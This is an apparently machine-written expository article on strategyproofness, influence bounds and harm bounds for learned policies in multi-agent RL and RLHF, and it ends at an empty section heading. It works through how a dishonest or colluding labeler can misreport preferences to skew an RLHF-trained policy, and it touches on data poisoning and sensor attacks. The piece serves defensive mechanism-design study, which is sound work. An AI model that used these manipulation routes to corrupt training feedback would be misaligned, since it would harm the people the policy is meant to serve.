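# Strategyproof guarantees for learned policies in multi-agent reinforcement learning

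## What a guarantee against strategic agents can mean

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and reward. It acts, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts to get higher scores later. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several such programs act in one environment, sometimes alongside people, and the outcome for each depends on what the others do. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jiang and Kong, 2026) lists path planning for drone swarms, voltage control in power grids and traffic signals among the uses of multi-agent reinforcement learning. Training produces a policy, a rule that maps what an agent observes to its actions.

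Other parties often have a stake in what a learned policy does. A firm may misstate its needs to get better service, a contributor may tamper with the training data, and a competitor may provoke the policy into an accident. Testing covers only the attacks that somebody thought of, while a proof can cover every strategy that a stated model allows. These proofs establish quite different things, and "strategyproof", a term from the theory of voting and auctions, has a narrower meaning than it may seem to.

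### The model and its terms

The usual model is the Markov game, also called a stochastic game. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) defines it as a set of agents, a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, the probability of each next state given the current state and everyone's actions, a reward function for each agent, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and a distribution over starting states. Most of what follows uses an invented example in which a warehouse robot with a learned policy shares a crossing with another firm's delivery cart. The state is the position of the two vehicles, each can go or wait at every step, and their joint action determines which vehicles get through and whether they collide.

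A policy πᵢ gives the probability of each action of agent i in each state. The robot's might be to wait with probability 0.95 whenever the cart is within two metres. The value of a state to agent i is the discounted sum of rewards it can expect from there when everybody follows given policies:

Vᵢ(s) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ Rᵢ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) | s₀ = s ]

If the robot is certain to earn a single reward of 1 at t = 2, and γ is 0.9, the value is 0.81.

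A policy's value depends on the other players' policies. Garrido-Merchán works through a two-state game between players with opposed interests in which one player's policy earns 6.711 against a particular opponent, although no policy can guarantee more than 4.737 against every opponent. The difference of 1.974 comes from the opponent's weak play, and a best-responding opponent would eliminate it. Good average scores in training are therefore no evidence of what a policy can guarantee.

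A best response is a strategy that gives an agent its highest payoff against the others' given strategies. If the robot always waits when it sees the cart, the cart's best response is always to go. In a Nash equilibrium, every agent plays a best response to the rest. In the prisoner's dilemma, the standard example, two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. A player gets more by defecting whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium, with a total payoff of 2 instead of the 6 from mutual cooperation. In an ε-Nash equilibrium, no agent can gain more than ε by changing its strategy alone, so mutual cooperation is an ε-Nash equilibrium here only if ε is at least 2.

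A mechanism is a rule that turns agents' reports into an outcome and, in some settings, payments. A report is whatever an agent communicates about itself, such as a bid or a stated preference. Suppose the warehouse operator asks both firms to rate the urgency of their deliveries from 1 to 10 and gives right of way to the firm with the higher number. The number is the report and the right-of-way rule is the mechanism. It is a poor mechanism because each firm does best to say 10, however urgent its deliveries are. A whole training procedure can also be a mechanism. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies one in which the reports are people's comparisons of pairs of behaviours and the outcome is a policy that an algorithm fits to those comparisons.

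### Three routes of influence

An agent can act on a learned policy through its reports, through the training data, or through its play.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, under one existing method, a single dishonest labeler can in the worst case make the resulting policy almost arbitrarily bad for the group. In their example, the labeler gains influence over the choice of policy by exaggerating its preference about a feature of the behaviour that matters to nobody, including itself.

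An attacker who targets the training data may alter recorded states, actions and other people's labels as well as its own. Preference labels belong to both routes, which differ here in what the proof assumes about the person behind the labels. The strategic labeler of Kleine Buening and colleagues wants a policy that it likes better, and misreports by labeling as someone with a different reward function would. They deliberately exclude a labeler who flips individual labels after the fact. Work on data corruption assumes that an attacker rewrites some fraction of the samples, whatever its motive. A guarantee proved for the strategic labeler therefore does not automatically extend to someone who edits the data directly.

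An agent takes the play route when it never touches the training pipeline and simply acts in the same environment. During training, its behaviour shapes what the policy learns. After training, it can look for weaknesses in the now fixed policy. Garrido-Merchán shows that if all the other policies are fixed, the remaining agent faces an ordinary Markov decision process, a decision problem with one decision maker, and an optimal solution is exactly a best response. The result fails if the others keep learning, because the agent's decision problem then keeps changing. Play also includes attacks on what a deployed policy observes. Zhu and colleagues consider an adversary that shifts the sensor readings of some team members by a limited amount, so that their own policies choose bad actions.

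One adversary can combine routes. The cart's owner could supply driving records from which the robot learns to yield late, then send the cart through the crossing at full speed. A proof that covers only the owner's reports would not apply to either step.

### Three guarantees

Strategyproofness concerns what an agent can gain by lying. Write dᵢ for agent i's truthful report, dᵢ′ for any other report it could make, d₋ᵢ for the reports of everyone else, π(d) for the policy that the learning rule produces, and Jᵢ for the expected return of a policy by agent i's true preferences. The rule is ε-strategyproof if, for every agent and all reports,

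Jᵢ(π(dᵢ, d₋ᵢ)) ≥ Jᵢ(π(dᵢ′, d₋ᵢ)) − ε

and strategyproof if this holds with ε = 0. Where the reports are random samples, as human comparisons are, Kleine Buening and colleagues take the expectation over the samples on each side.

The second-price auction is the textbook example of an exact guarantee. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If a bidder values the item at 10 and the highest rival bid is 7, any winning bid results in a price of 7 and a surplus of 3. Bidding 12 therefore gains nothing over bidding 10, while bidding 5 loses the auction and the surplus. If the bidder values the item at only 5, bidding 8 wins it for 7, a loss of 2. A bidder's own bid affects whether they win but not the price they pay if they do, so bidding one's true value is optimal whatever the others do.

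Learned policies usually have an ε above zero because the algorithm must estimate preferences from limited data. Kleine Buening and colleagues propose Pessimistic Median of MLEs, which fits a reward function to each labeler separately, combines the fits by taking medians, and picks the policy that does best under the least favourable reward consistent with the data. Under restrictions on the set of available policies, its ε for labeler i is of order κᵢ√(d/n), ignoring logarithmic factors, where d is the number of features in the reward, n is the number of comparisons per labeler, and κᵢ measures how well that labeler's examples cover the possible policies. Other things equal, quadrupling the number of comparisons per labeler would halve the limit on what a labeler can gain by lying.

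An influence bound needs a measure of harm, which strategyproofness does without. Zhu and colleagues attach a non-negative safety cost to each agent in every combination of state and actions, and add up the expected discounted costs over the team. Let H(σ) be the expected harm when the adversary follows strategy σ, let σ₀ be honest behaviour, and let Σ be the set of strategies that the model allows. An influence bound of Δ means

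max over σ in Σ of [ H(σ) − H(σ₀) ] ≤ Δ

For their sensor attack, Zhu and colleagues prove a bound that holds whatever the adversary's goal. It grows with the square of the number of compromised agents and in proportion to the permitted size of the disturbance. Whether the bound is low enough to be useful also depends on its constant factors.

Differential privacy gives a more general bound on the influence of reports. An algorithm is differentially private if changing one person's data changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^η, for some small η. McSherry and Talwar, in *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, showed that participants in such a mechanism have limited effect on the outcome and so a limited incentive to lie, under arbitrary utility functions. The lecture notes *Differential Privacy in Game Theory and Mechanism Design* (2014) state that no individual's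 choice of report can make any event more or less likely by a factor of more than about 1 + η. If a harmful event has a probability of 2% under honest reports and η is 0.1, one liar can raise that probability to at most 2.21%. Differential privacy thus protects against a spiteful agent by limiting what a lie can achieve. It gives that agent hardly any reason to be honest, because it leaves the agent roughly indifferent between lying and telling the truth.

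A harm bound limits the probability of the harmful event itself. With B as the set of harmful states, it has the form

max over σ in Σ of Pr(the game reaches B | σ) ≤ p

When the learned policy is fixed, one can compute the left-hand side, at least for small games, because the adversary's problem is then an ordinary decision problem with harm as its reward. Let hₜ(s) be the greatest probability of reaching B from s within t steps. It equals 1 for states in B, and h₀ is 0 everywhere else. For the other states,

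hₜ(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) hₜ₋₁(s′)

where a is the adversary's action, the sum runs over the next states s′, and P already includes the fixed policy's behaviour.

Suppose the robot approaches the crossing ten times in a shift. Each time the cart also enters, there is a 1% chance of a collision, which ends the game. An honest cart enters once per shift, so it has a 1% chance of a collision. The worst cart enters every time and collides with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. The harm bound is therefore 9.6% per shift, and the adversary's influence is about 8.6 percentage points. Over an unlimited number of approaches, the worst-case probability would be 1, so a harm bound is of little use without a stated time horizon.

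A harm bound of p always limits the change in harm probability to p as well. The probability under any strategy is at most p, the probability under honest behaviour is at least 0, and hence

Pr(reach B | σ) − Pr(reach B | σ₀) ≤ p − 0 = p

If the honest probability q is known, the limit tightens to p − q, as in the warehouse. The converse does not hold, because an influence bound of Δ on this probability implies only that harm occurs with probability at most q + Δ. A system that causes harm in 30% of honest runs can still have an influence bound of only one percentage point.

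Many influence bounds limit discounted cost, while a harm bound limits probability. If the first entry into B has cost 1 and everything else has cost 0, the probability of reaching B within T steps can be as high as the expected discounted cost divided by γᵀ. With γ = 0.99 and T = 100, that is about 2.7 times the expected discounted cost.

### Why strategyproofness does not exclude harm

Bidders A and B take part in a second-price auction for an item that A values at 10 and B values at 6. If both bid honestly, A wins, pays 6 and keeps a surplus of 4. If B instead bids 9 to hurt A, A still wins but pays 9, and A's surplus falls to 1. B gets nothing and pays nothing in either case. The auction is strategyproof for bidders who care only about their own surplus, and B's lie does not violate the strategyproofness inequality, which has no term for A's loss.

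Spite costs B nothing only if A bids more than 9, so B needs to know, or guess well, that A will. If A had bid 8, B would have won the item at a price of 8 and lost 2 on it.

Aradhye, Lagziel and Solan (2025), in *Mechanism Design with Spiteful Agents*, study agents who put their own payoff first and harm others only when doing so doesn't reduce that payoff. They call a mechanism spite-free incentive compatible if, when everyone reports truthfully, no agent can deviate to raise its own payoff, or to lower someone else's while leaving its own unchanged and raising nobody's. For a single item, and provided that honest participation never leaves a bidder worse off, they prove that only threshold mechanisms meet this condition. In a threshold mechanism, the seller approaches the bidders in a fixed order, offers each a price set in advance, and sells to the first who accepts. If A comes first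 at a price of 7, B's bid cannot change what A pays. However, every threshold mechanism that ever sells the item will sometimes sell it to a bidder who values it less than another does. For example, if B comes first at a price of 5, B could buy the item even though A values it more.

Aradhye and colleagues motivate their work with Israel's 5G spectrum auction of August 2020. The Cellcom group paid 30% more than the Pelephone group for an inferior bundle, and Cellcom's chief executive publicly accused the other bidders of choosing to hurt it. Cellcom argued in court that the auction's design permitted spiteful bidding, but it lost. The prices are consistent with spiteful bidding, but they are not enough to establish what the rivals intended.

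Some agents will accept a loss to harm others. *The Spite Motive and Equilibrium Behavior in Auctions* (Morgan, Steiglitz and Reis, 2003) gives a losing bidder a utility of −α(v − p), where v is the winner's valuation, p is the price the winner pays, and α is the weight on spite. For any positive α, bidding one's value is no longer a dominant strategy in the second-price auction. The paper works out a case with two bidders, valuations distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, α = 1 and an opponent who bids honestly. A bidder with valuation v then does best by bidding (v + 1)/2, which is above v unless v = 1. This yields an expected utility of 1/12, against 0 for honest bidding, even though the bidder sometimes wins at a price above what the item is worth to her.

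One could respond by including the spite in Jᵢ and requiring strategyproofness again. Formulas for this exist, but their scales can run in opposite directions. In *Non-Asymptotic Mean-Field Games* (2014), a weight of 0 describes a selfish player and 1 a completely malicious one, whereas in *Estimating Approximate Incentive Compatibility* (2019), bidders are more spiteful the closer their parameter is to 0. Including spite still leaves a second gap, because strategyproofness only concerns whether agents have reason to tell the truth. An agent with a harmful aim may tell the truth and have the policy serve that aim.

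A strategyproof rule can still produce a bad policy. For example, a training procedure that always adopts labeler 1's favourite policy is strategyproof, because labeler 1 gains nothing by misreporting it and nobody else's report has any effect. Under this dictatorial rule, the robot will ram carts if labeler 1 wants it to. The example is relevant because the argument of Kleine Buening and colleagues rests on a voting theorem that, without payments, allows few strategyproof rules other than dictatorship.

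Payments do not rule out harm either. A rule can pick the outcome with the highest total reported value and charge each agent the loss it causes to the others. Even if every agent reports truthfully, a firm that values a blocked crossing at 100 gets the blockage when it costs everyone else 60. The firm pays 60 and comes out 40 ahead. If the damage fell on people who submit no reports, the firm would pay nothing for it. To exclude harm, the designer has to define it and either bar harmful outcomes from the rule's choices or prove a bound on them.

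### Which methods apply to which route

Strategyproofness applies most naturally when agents submit reports. An agent that only takes actions has nothing to misreport, so the closest property is that the agents' policies form an ε-Nash equilibrium. Like strategyproofness, this limits how much an agent can gain by deviating, but not how much harm the deviation causes.

Harm bounds on a finished policy cover more of the routes. They hold however the training data was produced, because they are calculated from the policy itself. A shield, which is a filter that overrides any action from which the environment could force a harmful state, also works however the data was produced. Garrido-Merchán describes it as the winning strategy in a safety game, where the adversary wins if play ever reaches a harmful state. Both methods need a model of the environment that includes everything the adversary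 can do.

| Route | Strategyproofness | Influence bound | Harm bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | Second-price auctions and threshold mechanisms; charges equal to the loss caused to others; Pessimistic Median of MLEs, up to ε (Kleine Buening and colleagues) | Differentially private learning rules (McSherry and Talwar) | Removal of harmful outcomes from the rule's choices; a check of the policy for every possible report |
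| Training data | The rules for reports, and only where the data are the contributor's own stated preferences | Training methods that tolerate a limited fraction of altered samples; differentially private training | Worst-case calculation or shield for the finished policy |
| Play during or after training | Does not apply directly; nearest property is an ε-Nash equilibrium | Limits on added safety cost, for example under altered observations (Zhu and colleagues) | Worst-case calculation against a fixed policy; shields, also while the policy is still learning |

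## What strategyproof rules cannot achieve without payments

A dictatorial rule, which always picks one person's favorite outcome, is strategyproof. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory shows that if people can have any preferences, a deterministic rule that weighs several people's wishes and can select each of three or more outcomes is not strategyproof. The theorem extends to policies trained on human feedback.

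### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Suppose three firms share the warehouse crossing, and the operator asks each to rank four candidate policies for the robot, A, B, C and D. Under the Borda count, a policy gets 3 points for each first place, 2 for each second and 1 for each third, and the highest total wins. Two firms rank the policies A, B, C, D, and the third ranks them B, A, C, D, so A wins with 8 points to B's 7. If the third firm misreports its ranking as B, C, D, A, then A falls to 6 points and the firm gets its first choice, B.

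The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s, applies to voting rules that take a ranking from each voter and pick one winner without using chance. If voters may hold any ranking and at least three alternatives can win, every strategyproof rule is dictatorial, meaning that one fixed voter always gets their favourite among the alternatives that can win.

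The theorem fails if any of these conditions is dropped. When only two alternatives can win, majority voting is strategyproof, because voting against one's favourite can only help the other alternative. Strategyproof rules also exist for some restricted sets of preferences. For example, if the alternatives are speed limits and, on each side of their ideal, voters prefer limits closer to it, choosing the median ideal is strategyproof. The theorem also doesn't apply when there are payments, because voters then care about what they pay as well as which alternative wins.

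Randomisation helps only to a limited extent. Gibbard later showed that, when voters compare lotteries by expected utility, a strategyproof randomised rule must be a lottery over simple rules, each of which either depends on one voter's ballot alone or picks only from a fixed pair of alternatives. If there are at least three alternatives and the rule must also pick any alternative that everybody ranks first, only random dictatorship remains. This rule draws one voter, with probabilities fixed in advance, and picks that voter's favourite.

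### Learning one policy from several people's labels

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a policy on people's comparisons of pairs of behaviours when nobody can write down the reward directly. An algorithm fits a reward function to these labels, and reinforcement learning then searches for a policy that scores well on it. The usual model of the labels, called Bradley–Terry–Luce, says that a person with reward function r prefers behaviour τ₀ to τ₁ with probability

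exp(r(τ₀)) / [exp(r(τ₀)) + exp(r(τ₁))]

If τ₀ is worth 1 more than τ₁ to this person, they will choose it about 73% of the time.

When labelers disagree, the designer has to decide how to combine their judgments. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), technical reports often justify such choices only partly or not at all. The standard method pools all the labels and ignores who gave them. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) cites work showing that when labelers' preferences differ and are not recorded, this pooling amounts to an implicit Borda count, and so gives labelers the same kind of reason to lie as the third firm had.

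Kleine Buening and colleagues study methods that treat each labeler separately. In their model, labeler i's reward for action a in state s is rᵢ(s, a) = ⟨θᵢ, φ(s, a)⟩, a sum of known features φ(s, a) weighted by θᵢ. The aim is to maximise social welfare, defined as the average of the labelers' expected returns. They show by example that labelers can manipulate two existing methods even when estimates are perfect and there is no sampling noise.

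The first method, Pessimistic Social Welfare, maximises a cautious estimate of average welfare. Suppose action a has features (1/2, 1/2) and action b has features (3/4, 0). Labeler 1 has true weights (1, 0) and labeler 2 has (0, 1). If both report honestly, a has a total value of 1 and b has 3/4, so the method picks a and labeler 1 gets 1/2. If labeler 1 instead reports (1, −1), the apparent total for a drops to 1/2 while b stays at 3/4. The method then picks b, and labeler 1 gets a true value of 3/4.

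MaxMin-RLHF, which maximises the return of the worst-off labeler, can be manipulated with the same lie. If labeler 2 has weights (1/2, 1/2), honest reports lead to a, which is worth 1/2 to each labeler. If labeler 1 instead claims (1, −1), a appears worthless to labeler 1, and the method switches to b.

One liar can do far more damage than this. Suppose each labeler's weight vector can have length at most 1, and k − 1 honest labelers each put a weight of 1/(k − 1) on the first of three features. The remaining labeler's true weight is 1 on the second feature. Action a has features of about (0.990, 0, 0) and action b about (0, 0.1, 0.995), so total welfare is 0.99 under a and 0.1 under b. If the remaining labeler instead reports a weight of 1 on the third feature, which nobody cares about, b appears to be worth 0.995 and the method picks it. The liar gains 0.1, and total welfare falls by about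 90%.

This attack works because the liar's reported weight equals everyone else's combined. Rescaling each labeler's weights to length 1 would stop it when there are at least three labelers, but would not stop the first lie above. After rescaling, reporting (1, −1) still gives b an apparent total of 0.53, against 0.5 for a.

### The price of exact strategyproofness

A strategyproof method would avoid these attacks, but Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that it must sacrifice welfare. With k labelers, and rewards scaled so that each labeler's favourite action is worth 1, the average welfare of any strategyproof RLHF method is, in the worst case, at least (k − 1)/k below the optimum and at most 1/k of it. With ten labelers, the method can lose 90% of the optimal welfare. More data does not help, since the loss comes from the incentives and not from estimation error.

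The proof turns an election with m alternatives into an RLHF problem with a single state and m actions, one per alternative, each with its own feature. A labeler puts weight 1 on their favourite, 1 − δ on their second choice, and δ(m − j) on their j-th choice from the third onwards, where δ is tiny. These weights can express any ranking, so an RLHF method applied to such problems acts as a voting rule, with the chosen action as the winner. If the method is strategyproof, so is the voting rule, and by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem the rule must be a dictatorship or have at most two possible outcomes.

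Dictatorial rules and rules with only two possible outcomes can both produce far less total welfare than the best outcome would. Suppose labeler 1 is the dictator and ranks a₁ first and a₂ second, while everyone else ranks a₂ first and a₁ last. The rule picks a₁, for a total welfare of 1, although a₂ would yield k − δ. For a rule with two possible outcomes, suppose all the labelers agree and rank both outcomes below their top two. Total welfare is then close to 0, although their first choice would yield k.

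In the proof for randomised methods, each labeler has a different favourite, but all share the same second choice, a compromise drawn from a long list. A dictator always picks their own favourite, which gives a total welfare of about 1. A rule confined to two alternatives rarely includes the compromise. With ten labelers and 1,000 possible compromises, at least one compromise is chosen with a probability of at most 0.2%. When that one is the shared second choice, expected total welfare is about 1.02 out of a possible 10.

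This argument considers only dictatorships and two-outcome rules, but Gibbard's result for lotteries allows some others. For example, a rule that draws a labeler at random and tosses a coin between that labeler's top two choices is strategyproof, and it would choose the compromise half the time. The bound holds again if each labeler has 100 private favourites, all worth nearly 1, and ranks the compromise just below them. A strategyproof rule that treats all alternatives alike cannot give a lower place on a ballot more probability than a higher one, so the compromise, in 101st place, gets less than 1%. Favouring particular alternatives does not help in the worst case, because the compromise could be any of them.

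### The mean and the median

The lower bound assumes that labelers can rank three or more actions in any order. Suppose instead that the robot only has to choose between giving way at the crossing (+1) and taking precedence (−1). A labeler with weight w gets utility w from +1 and −w from −1. Three labelers have true weights of 0.3, 0.2 and −0.4. One rule chooses the action that matches the sign of the mean reported weight, and another uses the sign of the median.

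| Reported weights | Mean | Policy under the mean | Median | Policy under the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.2, −0.4 (all honest) | 0.033 | +1 | 0.2 | +1 |
| 0.3, 0.2, −1 (third labeler lies) | −0.167 | −1 | 0.2 | +1 |
| 0.1, 0.1, −0.9 (all honest) | −0.233 | −1 | 0.1 | +1 |

Under the mean, the third labeler can flip the policy by reporting −1, which raises his payoff from −0.4 to 0.4. Under the median, he cannot flip it, because any report below 0.2 leaves the median at 0.2 and a higher report can only raise it. The first two labelers already have the policy they want, so they have no reason to misreport.

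In the last row, the median selects the policy +1, which gives an average welfare of −0.233, while −1 would give 0.233. Two labelers with a weak preference outvote one with a strong preference because the median's sign depends only on how many labelers are on each side. A rule that chose −1 here would have to rely on the third labeler's report of how strong his preference is. It would then also choose −1 in the first row if the labeler at −0.4 claimed −0.9, since 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.9 is negative.

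### Pessimistic Median of MLEs

The four-step algorithm of Kleine Buening and colleagues extends the median rule to many features and to weights that must be estimated from labels.

1. For each labeler, compute the maximum likelihood estimate (MLE) of their weights, meaning the weights under which their labels are most probable.
2. Draw a confidence region around each estimate. For a failure probability of δ, its radius is of order √((d + log(k/δ))/n), with d features and n comparisons per labeler.
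3. Pick one weight vector from each region and take the median feature by feature. Doing this for every possible combination gives a set of candidate medians.
4. Score each policy by its return under the candidate median that is worst for it, and output the policy with the best score.

The guarantee requires the policies' average feature values to fill a hyperrectangle (a box in d dimensions), so that a policy can set each feature anywhere in its range without affecting the others. The best policy for a given set of weights then sets each feature to the top or bottom of its range, depending on the sign of its weight. Each feature becomes a separate vote between two options, a case the Gibbard–Satterthwaite impossibility theorem does not cover. If labelers could report their weights directly, the algorithm would be exactly strategyproof.

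Labelers still have some incentive to exaggerate when their weights are estimated. With the earlier weights of 0.3, 0.2 and −0.4, and confidence intervals that extend 0.25 either way, the candidate medians run from −0.05 to 0.45. Since their sign is uncertain, the cautious choice is the neutral value 0, which is worth nothing to the second labeler. If she labels as though her weight were 0.9, the candidates run from 0.05 to 0.55 and the policy moves to +1, which is worth 0.2 to her. Once there is enough data to shrink the intervals to less than 0.2 either way, she gets +1 by labeling honestly.

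This effect appears in the bound on what labeler i can gain from lying, which is of order κᵢ√(d/n). The coverage coefficient κᵢ is the maximum over policies π of ‖z_π‖ in the norm given by Σᵢ⁻¹. Here z_π is the vector of average features under π, and Σᵢ is the average of xxᵀ over the labeler's comparisons, where x is the difference in features between the two behaviours. Suppose there is one feature, which lies between −1 and +1. If every comparison sets +1 against −1, κᵢ is 1/2. If only one comparison in a hundred does and the rest show no difference, κᵢ is 5, and the same bound requires a hundred times as many comparisons. Labelers cannot affect κᵢ, because it depends on the examples they see and not on their answers.

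Ordinary guarantees for learning from fixed data require good coverage of only the best policy, but here the data must cover every policy, because a lie could lead to any of them. Kleine Buening and colleagues note that under a weaker guarantee, where honesty only has to be a good response when everyone else is honest, the data need only cover the policy that honest reports produce.

They also bound the shortfall in welfare, with probability at least 1 − δ, by a quantity of order

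√(d log(k/δ)/k) + k · C · √((d + log(k/δ))/n)

where C measures how well the labelers' data cover the welfare-maximising policy, taking the worst labeler. The bound holds for honest labelers and also for labelers who follow any weakly dominant strategy, because such a strategy may exaggerate a weight but never reverses its sign. The second term comes from estimation error, and its factor of k makes large groups expensive. Ignoring logarithms, doubling the number of labelers doubles this term unless each of them supplies four times as many comparisons, or eight times as many in total.

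The first term represents the gap between the median and the mean, and it is meant to vanish as the group grows. According to the supporting lemma, the median of weights drawn independently from a sub-Gaussian distribution, one whose extreme values are rare, approaches their average. This is true for symmetric distributions but fails for skewed ones. If two thirds of a population have weight 0.1 and one third have −0.9, a large sample will almost certainly have a median of 0.1 and a mean close to −0.233. The algorithm then picks the worse policy, however many labelers there are. It therefore needs an extra condition to converge to the optimum, for instance that each feature's weights have the same median and mean.

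Under the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, both bounds also contain the factor 2 + e^(−LB) + e^(LB), where L and B are the maximum allowed lengths of the feature and weight vectors. For decisions over H steps, HLB replaces LB in the exponents. With LB = 1, the factor is about 5 for a single step and about 22,000 for ten steps. Other things equal, the ten-step problem would need about 19 million times as many comparisons for the same guarantee. The proof therefore gives little assurance for long tasks, although the algorithm may do much better in practice than this worst-case bound.

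### Where the median rule stops working

Features that trade off against each other violate the hyperrectangle assumption. Suppose the robot can favour speed, with features (1, 0), or clearance, with features (0, 1), but not both. Three labelers have weights (0.5, 0.4), (0.2, 0.6) and (0.7, 0.55). The medians are 0.5 for speed and 0.55 for clearance, so the rule picks clearance. If the first labeler reports (1, −1), the median for speed rises to 0.7 and the rule picks speed. The lie raises her payoff from 0.4 to 0.5 and cuts total welfare from 1.55 to 1.4. Most real policies face such trade-offs. Kleine Buening and colleagues list restricted policy classes and non-linear rewards as open problems.

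Labelers can also collude, and two of them may gain by trading votes even when features are freely adjustable. For example, three labelers might have weights (1, −0.1), (−0.1, 1) and (−1, −1). If all three report honestly, the median weight is negative on both features, so the rule sets both to −1. The first two labelers then get −0.9 each and the third gets 2. If the first two each report a positive weight on the feature the other cares about most, both features flip to 1. The first two now get 0.9 each, and the third gets −2. An adversary who controls several accounts can do this without anyone else's agreement.

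### Ways round the theorem

The hyperrectangle is one way to restrict each choice to two options. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) presents another. It keeps the linear rewards but judges a model by how it answers questions with two possible responses each. The labelers vote on each question, and the rule must only ensure that an extra vote for a response never makes it less likely and that a unanimous vote always prevails. Every such rule is strategyproof, even if the policy cannot adjust features independently. The 1/k bound does not apply, because its proof needs a single decision with three or more actions. For the same reason, the positive result does not automatically cover a policy that chooses among many responses at once.

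Random dictatorship belongs to this family, since drawing a labeler at random for each question means choosing each answer with probability proportional to its votes. For the weights 0.1, 0.1 and −0.9, it picks +1 two thirds of the time and yields an average welfare of −0.078. This is better than the median's −0.233 but far below the optimal 0.233. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, when welfare counts more than one person and there are at least two dimensions of possible impact, no random dictatorship can guarantee any fixed fraction of optimal welfare. In the bad cases, as in the small example, a few people have strong preferences and a large majority has weak opposing ones.

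Such cases did not arise in the four datasets tested, which covered kidney allocation, food donation, trolley problems and responses from language models. The random dictatorship lost only a limited share of the best achievable welfare on all four. On the language-model data, which had 2,387 annotators, the random dictatorship, ordinary RLHF and direct welfare maximisation all left some people worse off than a model that answers at random. Setting a minimum for each person's welfare removed this harm but somewhat reduced average welfare. However, these minimums depend on what people report about themselves, and the construction does not ensure that honest reports are optimal.

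Wojtowicz and colleagues also show that pooled RLHF is nearly strategyproof in this two-response setting if people label consistently. The trained model has the same effect on welfare as one that answers each question in proportion to the labels. Consistency matters because a labeler who would honestly choose a response 73% of the time can increase its share by choosing it every time, while one who already chooses it every time cannot increase it further.

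A designer can instead accept a limited loss of accuracy. Huang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Efficiency Guarantees for Strategyproof Linear Regression*, work out exactly how large this loss must be for linear regression, where a program fits a linear formula to people's reported numbers. Each person has public features and one private number, and wants the formula's prediction for them to be close to that number. When the formula is a single constant, least squares returns the mean. If the true values are 0, 0 and 3, the mean is 1, and the third person can move it to 3 by reporting 9. This lie leaves the median at 0. The median's total squared error is 9, compared with 6 for the mean, and it is never more than twice the minimum.

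For a formula with d coefficients, the rule minimises a weighted sum of absolute errors, giving more weight to people whose predictions the formula can move more. No coalition can gain by misreporting without hurting one of its members. The squared error is at most d + 1 times the minimum, and no deterministic strategyproof rule can guarantee a smaller factor. Unlike the loss in RLHF, this factor does not grow with the number of people, because each person cares about only one prediction and has one ideal value for it.

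Randomisation can reduce the factor further if people mind the absolute error. The best factor is then 2 − 1/(⌈d/2⌉ + 1), which is about 1.83 with ten coefficients, compared with 11 for the deterministic rule. To achieve it, the rule draws about half as many people as there are coefficients, fits their reports exactly, and uses the remaining freedom to fit everyone else. The people it draws cannot improve on an exact fit, and the others have limited influence. If people mind the squared error instead, randomisation does not improve on d + 1. The best guarantee from Huang and colleagues therefore assumes that people mind the absolute error, which a designer would rarely know.

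A more modest option is to choose a voting rule that is harder to manipulate. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* suggests Condorcet-consistent rules, which elect any alternative that beats each of the others head to head. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to these rules too, so they may make lying harder or less rewarding, but they cannot remove the incentive to lie in every case.

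Payments can distinguish a strong preference from an exaggerated one, because only a labeler who really cares will pay enough to change the outcome. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid them because they think payments are often impractical.

### When labels do not express a preference

All of these results assume that each labeler has true preferences to report or hide. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is often false. Drawing on sixty years of behavioural research, they say people answer questions they have no opinion on, form preferences on the spot from the context, and read the same question differently. They consider such failures common in the value judgments that matter most for AI alignment. In two RLHF datasets, they found that people's inconsistencies were skewed in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent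 annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale.

The median algorithm could handle random inconsistency, because the Bradley–Terry–Luce model already allows for noise and more comparisons average it out. With a systematic bias, more comparisons would make the algorithm estimate the biased weights more precisely, and its bound would then limit gains measured by those weights instead of by what the labeler wants. The 18.6% figure also matters for the choice of labelers. The median, like majority voting, can change sign when a few people join or leave, and strategyproofness does not limit the influence of whoever selects the labelers.

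## Using payments to make truthful reports optimal

If agents pay for the effect of their reports on everyone else, honesty can be optimal even with many possible outcomes and no restriction on what agents want. The standard method is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, which generalises the second-price auction. The operator picks the outcome with the highest total reported value. Each agent pays the highest total value the others could have had without that agent, minus the total value they get under the chosen outcome. Under this rule, the firm in the earlier example paid 60 to block the crossing.

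### Two plans and three agents

Suppose the warehouse operator has to choose between two plans for the robot, X and Y, and three firms report these values:

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 8 | 0 |
| Agent 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Agent 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 9 | 7 |

X wins by 9 to 7. Agents 2 and 3 get 1 from X together, but would have got 7 from Y if agent 1 had been absent. Agent 1 therefore pays the difference of 6 and keeps a surplus of 2. Agents 2 and 3 pay nothing, because X would still have won if either one had been absent.

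As in the second-price auction, agent 1's claim affects whether it gets X but not the price it pays. That price is the lowest claim that would still get it X. Designers can set payments for neural allocation rules the same way. Agent 2 could get Y by claiming more than 7 for it, but it would then pay 7 for a plan worth 5 to it. The 7 is the 9 that agents 1 and 3 get from X minus the 2 they get from Y.

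### The sequential version and its proof

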